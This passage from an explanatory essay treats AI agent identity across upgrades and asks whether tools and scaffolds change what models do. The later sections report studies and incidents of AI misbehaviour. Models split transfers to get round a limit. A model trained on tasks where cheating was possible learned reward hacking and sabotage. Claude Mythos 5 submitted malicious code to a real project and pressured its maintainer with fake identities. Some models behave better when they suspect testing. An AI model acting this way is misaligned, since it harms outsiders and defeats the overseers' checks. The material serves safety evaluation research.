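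Arbel and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of its models, which Anthropic made partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. The commitment can reassure an agent only if what Anthropic preserves shares the agent's goals. There is a little evidence that having copies matters to some models. In experiments by Palisade Research, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the computer as holding their only copy.

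By this standard, adding the payment tool creates a different agent only if it changes the assistant's goals. Testers can investigate whether it does, but they have to infer goals largely from behaviour, and two instances with different goals may behave alike.

### If every edit makes a new agent

The strict whole-system view oddly implies that an assistant with persistent memory is replaced by a new agent whenever it saves a note, even just a supplier's address, because each note changes the configuration. A company that edited the instructions every morning would have a different agent each day, and no agent would last long enough to build up a record of good or bad work.

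The obvious remedy, treating small edits as leaving the agent the same, has a problem when the edits accumulate. The company could change one sentence of the instructions at a time, then one tool, then one permission, until its cautious invoice checker became an automated share trader. If each version is the same agent as the one before, the first and last are also the same agent, just as with a chain of small changes to the weights. Arbel and colleagues raise a similar case and concede that appealing to psychological continuity doesn't settle how much change an agent can survive.

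One reply is to accept that the share trader is the same agent. A corporation can outlast all its employees, managers and shareholders and still be the same company in law. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar legal shell for AI agents, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AIs run. Zhao and Zhao's line of descent has a similar effect, because an unbroken record of authorised changes links the trader to the invoice checker. If an engineer reinstalled the archived original on a spare server, that installation would be a copy without authority. However, a customer who knows only that an agent is the "same agent" in this sense learns about its ownership and history, and almost nothing about its behaviour.

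Others would say that an agent stays the same agent as long as it keeps its role. Perrier and Bennett suggest that when attributes change, identity may lie in a broader class that includes both the old and the new ones. An assistant that goes from drafting cheques to making transfers still pays suppliers, whereas a share trader does not. But both handle the company's money, so somebody has to choose how broad the class should be. One way to choose is Ferrario's proposal to judge by what a system is for.

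One could also deny that every small step leaves the agent fully the same. Clark and Chalmers allow that there may be no definite answer about whether someone has a belief in borderline cases, but they insist that the central cases are clear. Similarly, the invoice checker and the share trader could clearly be different agents even if no single edit turned one into the other. This is probably the best reply for a defender of the looser view, although it means that during part of the series of edits there is no fact about which agent the company has.

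Testers can also compare each version with the original instead of the previous one. Perrier and Bennett track drift this way, measuring how far an agent's description has moved from its starting point. Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and each edit moves the assistant 0.02 further in the same direction. Each edit is within the tolerance when compared with the previous version, but the sixth leaves the assistant 0.12 from the original. Like a tolerance for changes to the weights, this measure cannot establish whether the assistant is numerically the same agent. But the company can use it to tell when its test report describes a version the assistant no longer closely resembles.

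## The view that sameness depends on the purpose of the judgement

On this view, the question "Is it the same agent?" is incomplete until somebody says what the judgement is for. For example, an auditor and a lawyer might both ask it about an invoice assistant after a year of upgrades. The auditor wants to know whether last year's test report still describes the assistant, while the lawyer wants to know who answers for a payment it made in March. The auditor might reasonably conclude that it is a different agent, and the lawyer that it is the same one, without either being mistaken.

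### Locke's oak, prince and cobbler

The idea goes back to John Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. Locke writes that if someone removes one atom from a mass of matter, what remains is a different mass. But an oak that grows from a seedling into a great tree and then has branches cut off is still the same oak, because its parts continue to share one life. So even when the oak and the mass of matter occupy the same space, losing one atom would end the mass but not the oak.

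Locke concludes that before we can judge whether someone is the same, we must settle which idea the word we apply to him stands for. In his example, a prince's soul, with all the prince's memories, enters a cobbler's body. The resulting being is the same person as the prince, and accountable only for what the prince did, but the same man as the cobbler. We can't answer "Is it him?" until we know whether the question is about the man or the person.

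The word "agent" is at least as ambiguous. Loi cites work by Douglas and colleagues that distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self: around the weights, one running instance, a collective, a lineage, a character, or the system together with its scaffold. A single upgrade can preserve some of these selves and end others. Perrier and Bennett similarly write that an agent's identity over time depends on the level of abstraction at which someone picks it out.

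Strictly, Locke makes identity depend on the kind of thing, and purposes matter only because they determine which kind someone is asking about. *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts* (Carrara, 2009) describes relativists who go further. They replace absolute identity with many relations, each tied to a general term, and Leibniz's Law fails for these relations. The purpose view doesn't require this, because the weights and the product can be two things, like the mass and the oak, each with its own conditions for continuing to exist.

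### Function, commitments and level

Ferrario's theory is the most detailed attempt to state the conditions for sameness in AI systems. It builds on *The fine-grained metaphysics of artifactual and biological functional kinds* (Carrara and Vermaas, 2009), which treats an artifact's function as part of its essence. As Ferrario summarises their account, artifacts with the same function belong to the same kind. To be the same artifact within that kind, they must also share an operational principle (the rules by which the parts work together to perform the function) and a normal configuration (the usual arrangement of the parts). An aeroplane and a rocket, for example, both fly but have different operational principles.

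AI systems fit this account badly. There is no standard arrangement of parts for a chatbot, and what counts as working properly differs between a spam filter and an intensive care ward. Ferrario therefore keeps the function and replaces the rest with trustworthiness, which leaves three things to compare:

- The function is what the designers built the system to do, in a form such as "to predict X using Y".
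- The trustworthiness profile is the set of commitments the system must meet, which Ferrario calls contracts. One might be "maintain accuracy above 90%".
- The trustworthiness level, τ(t), is a number for how well the system meets those commitments at time t.

In Ferrario's toy example, accuracy is the only commitment:

τ(t) = 1 if accuracy is at least 0.9; 0.5 if it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9; 0 otherwise

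Write φ for a kind of system, defined by its function, and P for a profile. For two systems x and y that went into service at the same time, the criterion of identity at a time is

x(t) =_φ y(t) ⟺ x and y are both of kind φ at t, P_x(t) = P_y(t), and τ_x(t) = τ_y(t)

The criterion of identity over time compares one system with itself:

x(t₁) =_φ x(t₂) ⟺ x is of kind φ at both times, P_x(t₁) = P_x(t₂), and τ_x(t₁) = τ_x(t₂)

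Neither formula includes weights, scaffolds or tools, so a developer could replace all of them and keep the same system, provided it did the same job, under the same commitments, at the same level.

### Equal levels or compatible levels

Ferrario's introduction requires only "compatible" levels, but the formal definition requires equal ones. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) restates both criteria with "the same" levels. The wording matters because "compatible" suggests "close enough", and closeness isn't transitive. A tolerance for changes to the weights had the same problem, and Ferrario's appendix rejects conditions based on distance because of it.

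Equality is transitive, but it would seem absurdly strict if τ were simply the accuracy, because a system that slipped from 94.1% to 94.0% would cease to exist. The steps in the toy function prevent this by giving every accuracy from 90% upwards the same level. However, a small drop across the edge of a step still ends the system. A fall from 90% to 89.9% does so, even though a fall from 99% to 90% does not.

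The formula also fits poorly with one of Ferrario's own examples. A bug causes a fitness app to give some users worse workouts, and its level falls. Engineers replace the model but keep the profile, and tests show that the level has recovered. Under the formula, the repaired app is the original one, since kind, profile and level all match. Ferrario instead concludes that the app did not persist, so the marketing team may fairly sell it as new. He compares it to a watch that someone takes apart and reassembles, which he regards as a different watch. He says the criterion relies on a continuous path between the two times. If that path must stay on one level throughout, the app fails the test, but the definition would have to include that condition. Most people also think, contrary to Ferrario, that a watch taken apart for cleaning is the same watch when they get it back.

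A more basic difficulty concerns identity at a time. Ferrario imagines two parcel-sorting machines in a warehouse that run different models but have equal profiles and levels. On his criterion they are identical as sorting robots, which he says the management finds hard to accept. The management has reason to doubt this, because by Leibniz's Law things in different places at the same time cannot be numerically identical. A relativist could say that they are one sorting robot and two machines, but Ferrario follows the philosopher E. J. Lowe, who holds that there is only one relation of identity. The criterion makes better sense as a test of whether two systems are equivalent for a given job. Ferrario wants more from it than that, but such a test may be all the auditor needs.

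### The four upgrades under Ferrario's criterion

Suppose the company defines the assistant's function as judging whether an invoice matches an order. The company makes two commitments: the assistant will catch at least 90% of mismatches, and it will ask a person whenever a document is illegible. The level is 1 if the assistant meets both, 0.5 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither.

After the company adds the payment tool, the assistant still checks invoices, so it may well be the same invoice checker. But it is a new payment agent, because it could not pay anything before. The purpose view is most convincing here because both descriptions are useful and compatible.

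But Ferrario allows designers to describe a function as broadly or as narrowly as they like, and the company might have written "to process supplier invoices" from the start. Paying them would then fall under the old function, and whether the agent is the same would depend on the profile. A careful company would add a commitment, perhaps that the assistant never transfers more than £5,000 without a clerk's approval, and so have a new agent, while a company that carelessly added nothing would keep the old one. A defender can answer that the profile should contain whatever commitments the setting requires, whether or not the company wrote them down. This fits the spirit of the theory, but someone other than the company then has to decide what belongs in the profile.

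The planning loop replaces much of the scaffold but may leave the agent the same, provided the assistant still catches enough mismatches and asks about illegible pages. On the strict whole-system view, it would be a new agent however well it did these things.

An assistant given persistent memory may not become a different agent until later. If its notes slowly fill with mistakes and its detection rate falls below 90% in July, it becomes a different agent in July, even though nobody changed the code that month. This may happen sooner if the company adds a commitment about how long the assistant keeps suppliers' details.

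Ferrario considers retraining part of the nature of AI systems, because a system that nobody retrains gets worse as the world changes around it. So fine-tuning can keep the assistant the same agent, whereas on the equipment view its new weights would make it a different one.

### Agents that get safer, and who writes the profile

Suppose the assistant catches 80% of mismatches, and better training raises this to 95%. Its level rises from 0.5 to 1, and because the two levels are unequal, the old agent has ceased to exist under the formula. An improvement from 91% to 99% would make no difference, since both are on the top step. Most of Ferrario's examples concern systems that deteriorate, but the formula treats improvement the same way. New safety commitments have a similar effect. In the 2026 paper, Ferrario describes a hospital triage system whose provider adds explanations of its decisions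 and constraints to make it fairer to older patients. These additions change its profile, so the system does not persist unless its contracts had provided for them.

Identity has to hold in both directions, so requiring only that the level not fall, τ(t₂) ≥ τ(t₁), doesn't work. Under that rule, the improved assistant would be the same agent as the old one, but the old one would not be the same agent as the improved one. Ferrario's defenders are probably better off accepting that the improved assistant is a different agent. For an auditor, "a new system" need only mean that the old level no longer describes it. This is still a strange use of words, since nobody thinks that a driver who becomes more careful has been replaced.

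Designers usually write the profile, which gives them a good deal of power over whether two systems count as the same. Ferrario gives the example of a vendor that offers two face-recognition systems for border control at airports. They are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor charges much more for it as a different product. The authorities reply that speed is irrelevant when passengers are queuing anyway. Whether these are one system or two depends on whether speed is among the commitments. This vendor gains if the systems count as different, but a provider that wants to avoid an expensive new assessment gains if its modified system counts as the same. Ferrario warns that providers may exploit vague rules, and they have a reason to do so under the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

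Combining several commitments into one level gives providers further latitude, because a gain on one commitment can offset a loss on another. Suppose the company scores the assistant's accuracy and its caution out of 100 and averages them. An assistant that goes from 90 and 90 to 99 and 81 has the same average, so it counts as the same agent even though it has become noticeably less careful with money. Ferrario accepts such trade-offs because he thinks judging each commitment separately would set off too many needless alarms. To guard against abuse, he proposes that providers declare and justify their measures and weightings in a standard format.

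Ferrario also supplies a checklist for auditors who must decide whether two systems are the same. An auditor who decides they are the same must still state which tests and documents can be reused, and for how long. To do that, the auditor has to examine the particular properties of each system, so it is unclear what the verdict on identity added.

### Parfit on what matters

Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, argues that such verdicts add very little, even when the question is whether we ourselves will survive. One of his simpler examples is an audio system with some of its components replaced. If I already know what happened to every component, asking whether it is still the same system is only asking whether to call it that. A law could stipulate that a system stays the same if the new parts cost less than half its original price. Parfit calls such rulings "mere decisions".

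Parfit argues that personal identity just consists in other facts, such as the continuity of a brain and of memories and intentions, and that when one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter, rationally or morally. He concludes that identity itself does not matter. Mark Johnston objected that the other facts might matter because of what they make up. A beating heart, for example, may matter because it is part of being alive. Parfit thinks this treats words as more important than reality. If an irreversibly unconscious patient's heartbeat is not good in itself, he says, calling the patient "alive" cannot make it good.

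Parfit supports the conclusion with an imaginary operation. If surgeons destroyed half of my brain and moved the other half into a new body, I would survive, assuming that either half could support my whole mental life. Now suppose they move each half into a different body. Two people wake up, and they cannot both be me, because they are different people. Yet each is related to me exactly as the survivor was in the first operation. That relation still includes everything that mattered, so identity was not what mattered. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, Gustafsson (2018) finds that the argument fails against the claim Parfit meant to attack, which is that what matters is being identical with someone alive at the later time. Gustafsson then develops a version of the argument that he finds does succeed.

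The company can routinely copy the assistant to two servers and let the copies save different notes. Neither copy has a better claim to be the original, and the company loses nothing by leaving the question open. It can instead check which weights, instructions and permissions each copy has, and how often each misses a duplicate invoice. In an earlier paper, Parfit attacked the belief that we must settle the question of identity before we can answer questions about survival, memory and responsibility.

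However, the move depends on knowing the other facts, and Parfit concedes that people who ask about identity usually don't know them. A patient who asks "Am I about to die?" wants to find out what will happen to her body. Similarly, an engineer can read the assistant's tools and permissions from a file, but testers have to discover how it will behave with access to money. An employee who asks whether it is "still the same agent" may be asking how it will behave, and deserves an answer to that question rather than an explanation of the word "same".

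### Recognising a character without finding its bearer

Some people seem to care about more than a list of properties. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) considers household robots that live with someone for years, and notes that a robot may keep running after an update without its user feeling that the old companion is still there. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) requires more of conversation partners than doing the same job equally well. They must have lasting memory, stable goals, the ability to correct errors, a consistent voice and a steady role.

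Loi suggests that people in such cases may be recognising a character, and that they can do so without identifying any lasting individual. Users of Claude sometimes remark that a reply "is so Claude" without knowing which model or process produced it. Experienced listeners can likewise hear that an unfamiliar guitar solo is in David Gilmour's style, even if somebody else is playing. A new conversation can have the familiar character from its first line, although it carries nothing over from earlier ones, and a long conversation can lose that character halfway through.

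If Loi is right, users can lose something real when a character disappears, even if the same system continues, but may not lose it when a new system preserves the character. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, users complained about losing its warmth as well as its abilities, and the company restored access. Loi considers the episode suggestive but far from decisive. The claim that users track a real character still needs testing, and he proposes having raters judge unfamiliar replies with the brand name and well-known pet phrases removed, which could show that they recognise only a stereotype.

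Loi also distinguishes character from Ferrario's trustworthiness profile. After fine-tuning, the invoice assistant could still meet every commitment but explain discrepancies in a curt way that staff dislike. It would be the same system for the auditor, but not for someone who had grown fond of its manner.

### Keeping a name for the record

Locke would say that people are free to use words as they please, but that once they have fixed a meaning, it is usually not hard to determine whether a thing is the same. The original question can therefore still be answered even if everyone may bring a different criterion. The company may choose a criterion, but it can't choose whether the upgraded assistant meets it. Nor can it switch criteria so that it can tell customers the assistant is the agent they have always trusted and then, when a payment goes wrong, tell a court that the agent responsible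 no longer exists.

But responsibility seems to need something that lasts. Locke called "person" a forensic term, used to assign actions and their merit to somebody. If the assistant sends £4,000 to the wrong firm in March and someone discovers the mistake in June, a list of the assistant's properties that have continued since March does not determine who must repay the money. Arbel and colleagues argue that deterrence also needs something lasting.

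A familiar character would not be enough to establish an agent's identity for security purposes. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents keep to a declared identity, distinguishes such consistency from proof that two runs belong to the same security principal, the account-holder to which a computer system grants access. An impostor might imitate the assistant perfectly, so a bank should check credentials and ignore manner.

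Courts already choose criteria that they can apply. On Locke's theory, a man who cannot remember what he did when drunk is arguably not the person who did it, but courts punish him anyway because they can prove the act and cannot verify the forgetting. The company could likewise keep one name and one account for the assistant through every upgrade, and log the exact configuration behind each payment under a version number. A court could then use the name to trace who is responsible for the £4,000, and a tester could use the version number to find the configuration that sent it.

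## Whether tools change what a model chooses to do

Suppose the invoice assistant's instructions forbid any transfer above £5,000 without a clerk's approval. While it was only a chatbot, testers asked it about this rule many times, and it always answered correctly. Then the company adds the payment tool. On the equipment view, the tool creates a new opportunity but doesn't change the model's dispositions, so an assistant that was inclined to respect the rule before still is. If the agent is the whole system, the tool helps determine its choices, so we can't assume that the inclination survived.

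Researchers can test whether tools change a model's choices by giving it the same request with and without a tool. When models have tools, they often break rules they follow in conversation, but explaining why is much harder than observing the difference.

### A bank transfer with and without a tool

The most direct experiment comes from Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They built a simulated bank with a limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer and a ban on splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. Each model then received the same requests and rules under three conditions:

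- With no tools, the model could only reply in text.
- In the "Soft World", it had a tool for making transfers and another for writing to a log file, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them go through.
- In the "Hard World", it had the same two tools, but the bank blocked forbidden transfers.

With both worlds, the researchers could count attempted violations separately from completed ones. They tested two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on five kinds of request. Each model ran 50 requests of each kind under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,500 runs. None of the requests came from an attacker, and nobody told the models to evade the rules.

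The table gives the share of runs with a violation. In the text-only columns, a violation is advice that breaks the bank's policy. In the columns with tools, it is a forbidden transfer that the model attempted or completed.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
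| Ambiguity: the transfer is called an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Complexity: the model must do arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Authority: the request claims an administrator's override | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Utility: the request describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000, mentioned the limit and called the payment an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that it could not make the transfer because the amount was over the limit. In the Soft World, it said it would make two transactions and sent $1,000 twice. In the Hard World, it tried to send the full amount, and the bank blocked the transfer.

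The rates differed a good deal between the models, and pressure did not always raise them. Llama broke the limit in 63% of baseline runs but only 12% of emergency runs, so a request designed to put it under pressure apparently made it more careful. Mistral never broke the limit in baseline runs but did in about three quarters of the runs where the request called the transfer an internal adjustment. A company that had tested Mistral only with plain requests would have concluded that the transfer tool was safe.

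### Problems with the comparison

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools is a "primary driver" of unsafe behaviour. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

The most important limitation of this comparison is that a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so its rate of violations by action is zero whatever it is inclined to do. It also has an extra reason to refuse, since it couldn't carry out the request even if the rules allowed it. The researchers acknowledge that the text-only condition tests only what the model writes. The rate of bad transfers may well be alarming, but subtracting the rate of bad advice from it doesn't measure how much the tool changed the model, because the two rates measure different behaviors.

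The abstract also overstates the contrast. It describes both models as perfectly compliant without tools, but the results show that Mistral's advice broke the policy in up to 18% of runs for some kinds of request. In the emergencies, Mistral broke the policy in 18% of runs both with and without tools. The researchers inspected the bad advice, and what they found suggested that Mistral had mostly misunderstood the rules. If so, some of its forbidden transfers may have been misunderstandings too. The complexity requests raise a similar doubt, because a model that gets the sum wrong can exceed the limit without any inclination to break it. The experiment counts such failures of capability together with deliberate evasions.

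The figures for attempted and completed violations have a different problem. For the complexity requests, Yu and colleagues report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%, and they infer that the bank's enforcement hid about half of the model's unsafe intentions. Write A for the share of runs with an attempt, b for the share of attempts that the bank blocks and C for the share of runs with a completed violation. Then

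C = A(1 − b)

In the Soft World, the bank blocks nothing, so every attempted violation should be completed. In the Hard World, the bank blocks every attempt, so none are completed. The researchers say that the 82% attempt rate comes from the Hard World and the 41% completion rate from the Soft World, but then enforcement can't explain the difference, because the Soft World had none. The gap may only reflect that half of the runs took place in a bank that blocked everything. The researchers give 100 as the number of runs, which is the total for both worlds. If Llama attempted violations equally often in each, the completed violations would be exactly half of the attempts, or 41 out of 100.

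The 2,000-dollar transfer is puzzling for a related reason. The researchers set both models to always choose the most probable next token, and they say the models saw the same things in both worlds. The model should therefore have made the same first move in each, but it split the payment in one and sent the full amount in the other. Either the software was less predictable than the researchers intended, or something else differed between the two conditions.

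Both models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment covers only one task, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do with a payment tool.

Even so, the experiment is hard to dismiss. Llama could have offered in plain text to split the payment in two, but it never gave that kind of advice in 250 text-only runs. With tools, it broke the limit in most of the runs for three of the five kinds of request. Its choices seem to differ in some way when it has tools, but it isn't clear how.

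### Three explanations for the gap

One possibility is that Llama was always inclined to complete the payment but couldn't act on that inclination in conversation, so the tool only revealed it. If so, testers should be able to find the inclination without a working tool, for instance by asking the chatbot to write the exact transfer order that a clerk will submit. Violations should also become more common as they become easier, because only obstacles were holding the model back. This explanation fits the equipment view, since it implies that the agent is the same one as before and its testers were wrong about it.

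The new context may also have created the disposition. After fifty tool calls, the model's prompt looks nothing like a chat, and this might change how it chooses. If so, its choices should shift even on tasks where the tool is no help, a dummy tool with a similar description should have some of the same effect, and the effect should grow or fade as the history gets longer. This explanation favours the whole-system view, because the tendency would belong to the model and its surroundings together.

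Another possibility is that the model's choices did not change and the two tests measured different things. The chat test measured whether Llama could state the rule, and the tool test measured whether it followed the rule. Many people can state a rule they don't follow. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when testers score the same act in the same way in both conditions, for example by counting only violations where the model's own text shows that it knew it was over the limit. That result wouldn't favour either view about what the agent is. It fits most easily with the purpose view, since the chat test was a good test of something other than what the company needed to know.

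These explanations can all be partly true of the same gap, and Yu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate them.

### Safety tests with real tools

The scoring method alone can make a large difference to how unsafe a model appears. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a real browser, command line and file system inside a sealed environment, along with a tool for messaging simulated colleagues. The 356 tasks included some with a malicious user or a manipulative colleague. The researchers scored each run twice. A script checked whether anything unsafe had happened, such as the deletion of a protected file, and another language model read the whole run and judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely, including in attempts that failed.

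OpenAI's o3-mini was the worst of the seven by the judge's count, behaving unsafely in 73% of the runs where it had the opportunity, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the best, at 49%. But o3-mini was the best by the script's count, at 32%, while Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 49% and GPT-5 had 52%. Both counts covered the same agents and runs. The ranking probably changed because o3-mini often tried something unsafe and failed to finish it. It completed only 17% of the tasks correctly, compared with 40% for GPT-5. This is better evidence than the transfer experiment for the view that testers should count attempts as well as outcomes, because an agent that fails to do harm today may succeed after its next upgrade.

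Between 35% and 49% of the tasks also ended before the agent reached any point where it could do harm, often because it got lost on a website or could not log in. A better browser will let such an agent reach more of those points. It could then commit more unsafe acts in total without any change in its inclinations, as we would expect on the revealed-disposition account.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report some support for an earlier finding that a browsing tool can make unsafe behaviour more likely by overloading the agent's context with text. If that is right, the browser gives the model new actions and also makes it worse at attending to what it should and should not do. However, their paper, *OpenAgentSafety*, has no text-only condition, so it can't show how the same models would have treated the same requests in conversation.

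MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to such a comparison in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks.

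Here the researchers knew that the bad habits were in the weights, because they had seen the model acquire them during training. A tester who saw only the chats would have thought the model was safe, and giving it tools would have revealed the mistake. This is probably the clearest case of a hidden disposition, but it is not a pure one, because the safety training did change how the model behaved in chats, though it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. One remedy that worked was more varied safety training, which suggests that good conduct in chats need not extend to tool use unless training covers such situations.

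### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, a much stronger model acted against real people during a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network.

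Some agents went well outside that network. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

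Internet access was part of the cause, because without it there would have been no maintainer to deceive. Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, pointed instead to agents repeatedly choosing routes their operators had not authorised. He suspects a tendency that appears in several developers' models may be hard to remove. Mitchell's remark places the cause mainly in the configuration and Hobbhahn's mainly in the models, though neither was discussing which of the two is the agent.

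Internet access can also change an agent's effect on the world without changing its choices. Anthropic identified four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. If Claude believed what it was told, it made the same choices it would have made in a sealed test, and only the consequences differed.

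### Acting and answering in the replays

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so the institute investigated whether it had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the model submitted the malicious code. They summarised its history and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue the task with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

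After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but after sixteen it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the researchers added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Every replay had the same starting point, so this experiment compares acting with answering and does not show what the model would have done with fewer tools. Mythos 5 could give the right answer from the same summary it was acting on, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the gap. The institute's researchers suggest that the model's safety training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. This resembles what MacDiarmid and colleagues found, but the institute did not have the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm the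 explanation.

Some of the results fit the idea that the context of the task creates the tendency. The researchers interrupted Mythos 5 after every step to ask about the maintainer. The longer it worked, the more likely it was to say that the maintainer was simulated, even though the evidence did not support this. Its reasons were often poor. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the bad arguments always favored continuing.

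Other models also continued the attack when the researchers gave them the same half-finished task. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, often continued while saying, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The exception was Opus 5.5. These models were continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had made, and an agent may be more willing to finish a plan already under way than to start one.

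But part of the gap depends on how the researchers phrased the question. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear mismatch between words and behaviour. The mismatch mostly disappeared in GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1, where it was slight at most. Testers should therefore be wary of treating a model's answer to one question as its settled opinion.

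### Obstacles and test awareness

The institute then built 100 similar simulated scenarios, in which models begin with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a cybersecurity task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did.

The two zeros probably have different causes. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, its written reasoning mostly said that attacking would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they did not go through with an attack. If the written reasoning is accurate, GPT-5.5 was held back by a lack of means, and better tools might raise its rate above zero without changing its inclinations, which is what we would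 expect if the equipment view is right. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they cannot independently verify what a model writes in its reasoning, and that many runs involved mixed motives.

The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often recognised that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have better dispositions, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

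In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the correct statement that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but it might have acted differently with tools it believed were real. The company could have the same problem if it tested its invoice assistant on a simulated bank. If the assistant recognised the bank as fake, it might pay an invoice it would otherwise have queried, or the reverse, so the test might not show how it handles real payments.

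## Whether scaffolds change behaviour, ability or only the measurement

The company also plans to give the invoice assistant the planning loop with sub-agents. Suppose it adds the loop, reruns its old safety tests and finds that the score has dropped by seven points. The assistant may have become more careless with money. It may have become less able, perhaps because one sub-agent never receives the page with the order number. Or the scaffold may have altered the test questions before they reached the model, so that the old and new scores measure different things and the company mainly needs a better test.

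### How three common scaffolds work

- ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting") is the basic agent loop of tool calls and results, with the model writing out its reasoning before each call.
- Multi-agent review adds a critic. One run of the model drafts an answer, a second run with different instructions looks for mistakes or anything unsafe in the draft, and the first may then revise it.
- Map-reduce divides the work. One run splits the task into smaller questions, a separate worker answers each of them, and a final run combines the answers.

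A ReAct agent checking an invoice would look up the order, compare the totals and then check the supplier, with its earlier findings still in its prompt. A map-reduce worker might receive only the question "Is £4,180 the right total for these items?" If the supplier had changed its bank details last week, the worker would not have that information unless the run that wrote the question had included it.

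### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same test questions directly and through each of these scaffolds. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, when to refuse a request, and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The October 2026 version, which replaces the figures from March, analyses 60,112 scored runs.

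Models gave a safe answer in 75.9% of runs without a scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with multi-agent review and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce therefore lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points, and dividing 1 by this difference gives the number of questions per extra failure:

1 ÷ 0.073 ≈ 14

The model fails on about 24 of 100 questions when it answers directly and about 31 with map-reduce. The other two scaffolds each lowered the score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct answering if its score was reliably within 2 points, and both met that standard.

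But the average change can be small even when some individual changes are large. The bias benchmark asks questions about short passages, and the right reply is "unknown" when the passage doesn't contain the answer. With multi-agent review, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on passages without the answer but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contained it.

The critic's instructions may be responsible. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only how forcefully the instructions told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by no more than 4 points for any model. The most forceful version lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2, and models more often answered "unknown" when the passage stated the answer. An equally forceful instruction to look for misconceptions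 raised every model's score on the misconception questions. When a company upgrades an agent by adding a reviewer, its description of the upgrade therefore needs to include what it told the reviewer to look for.

### The missing answer options

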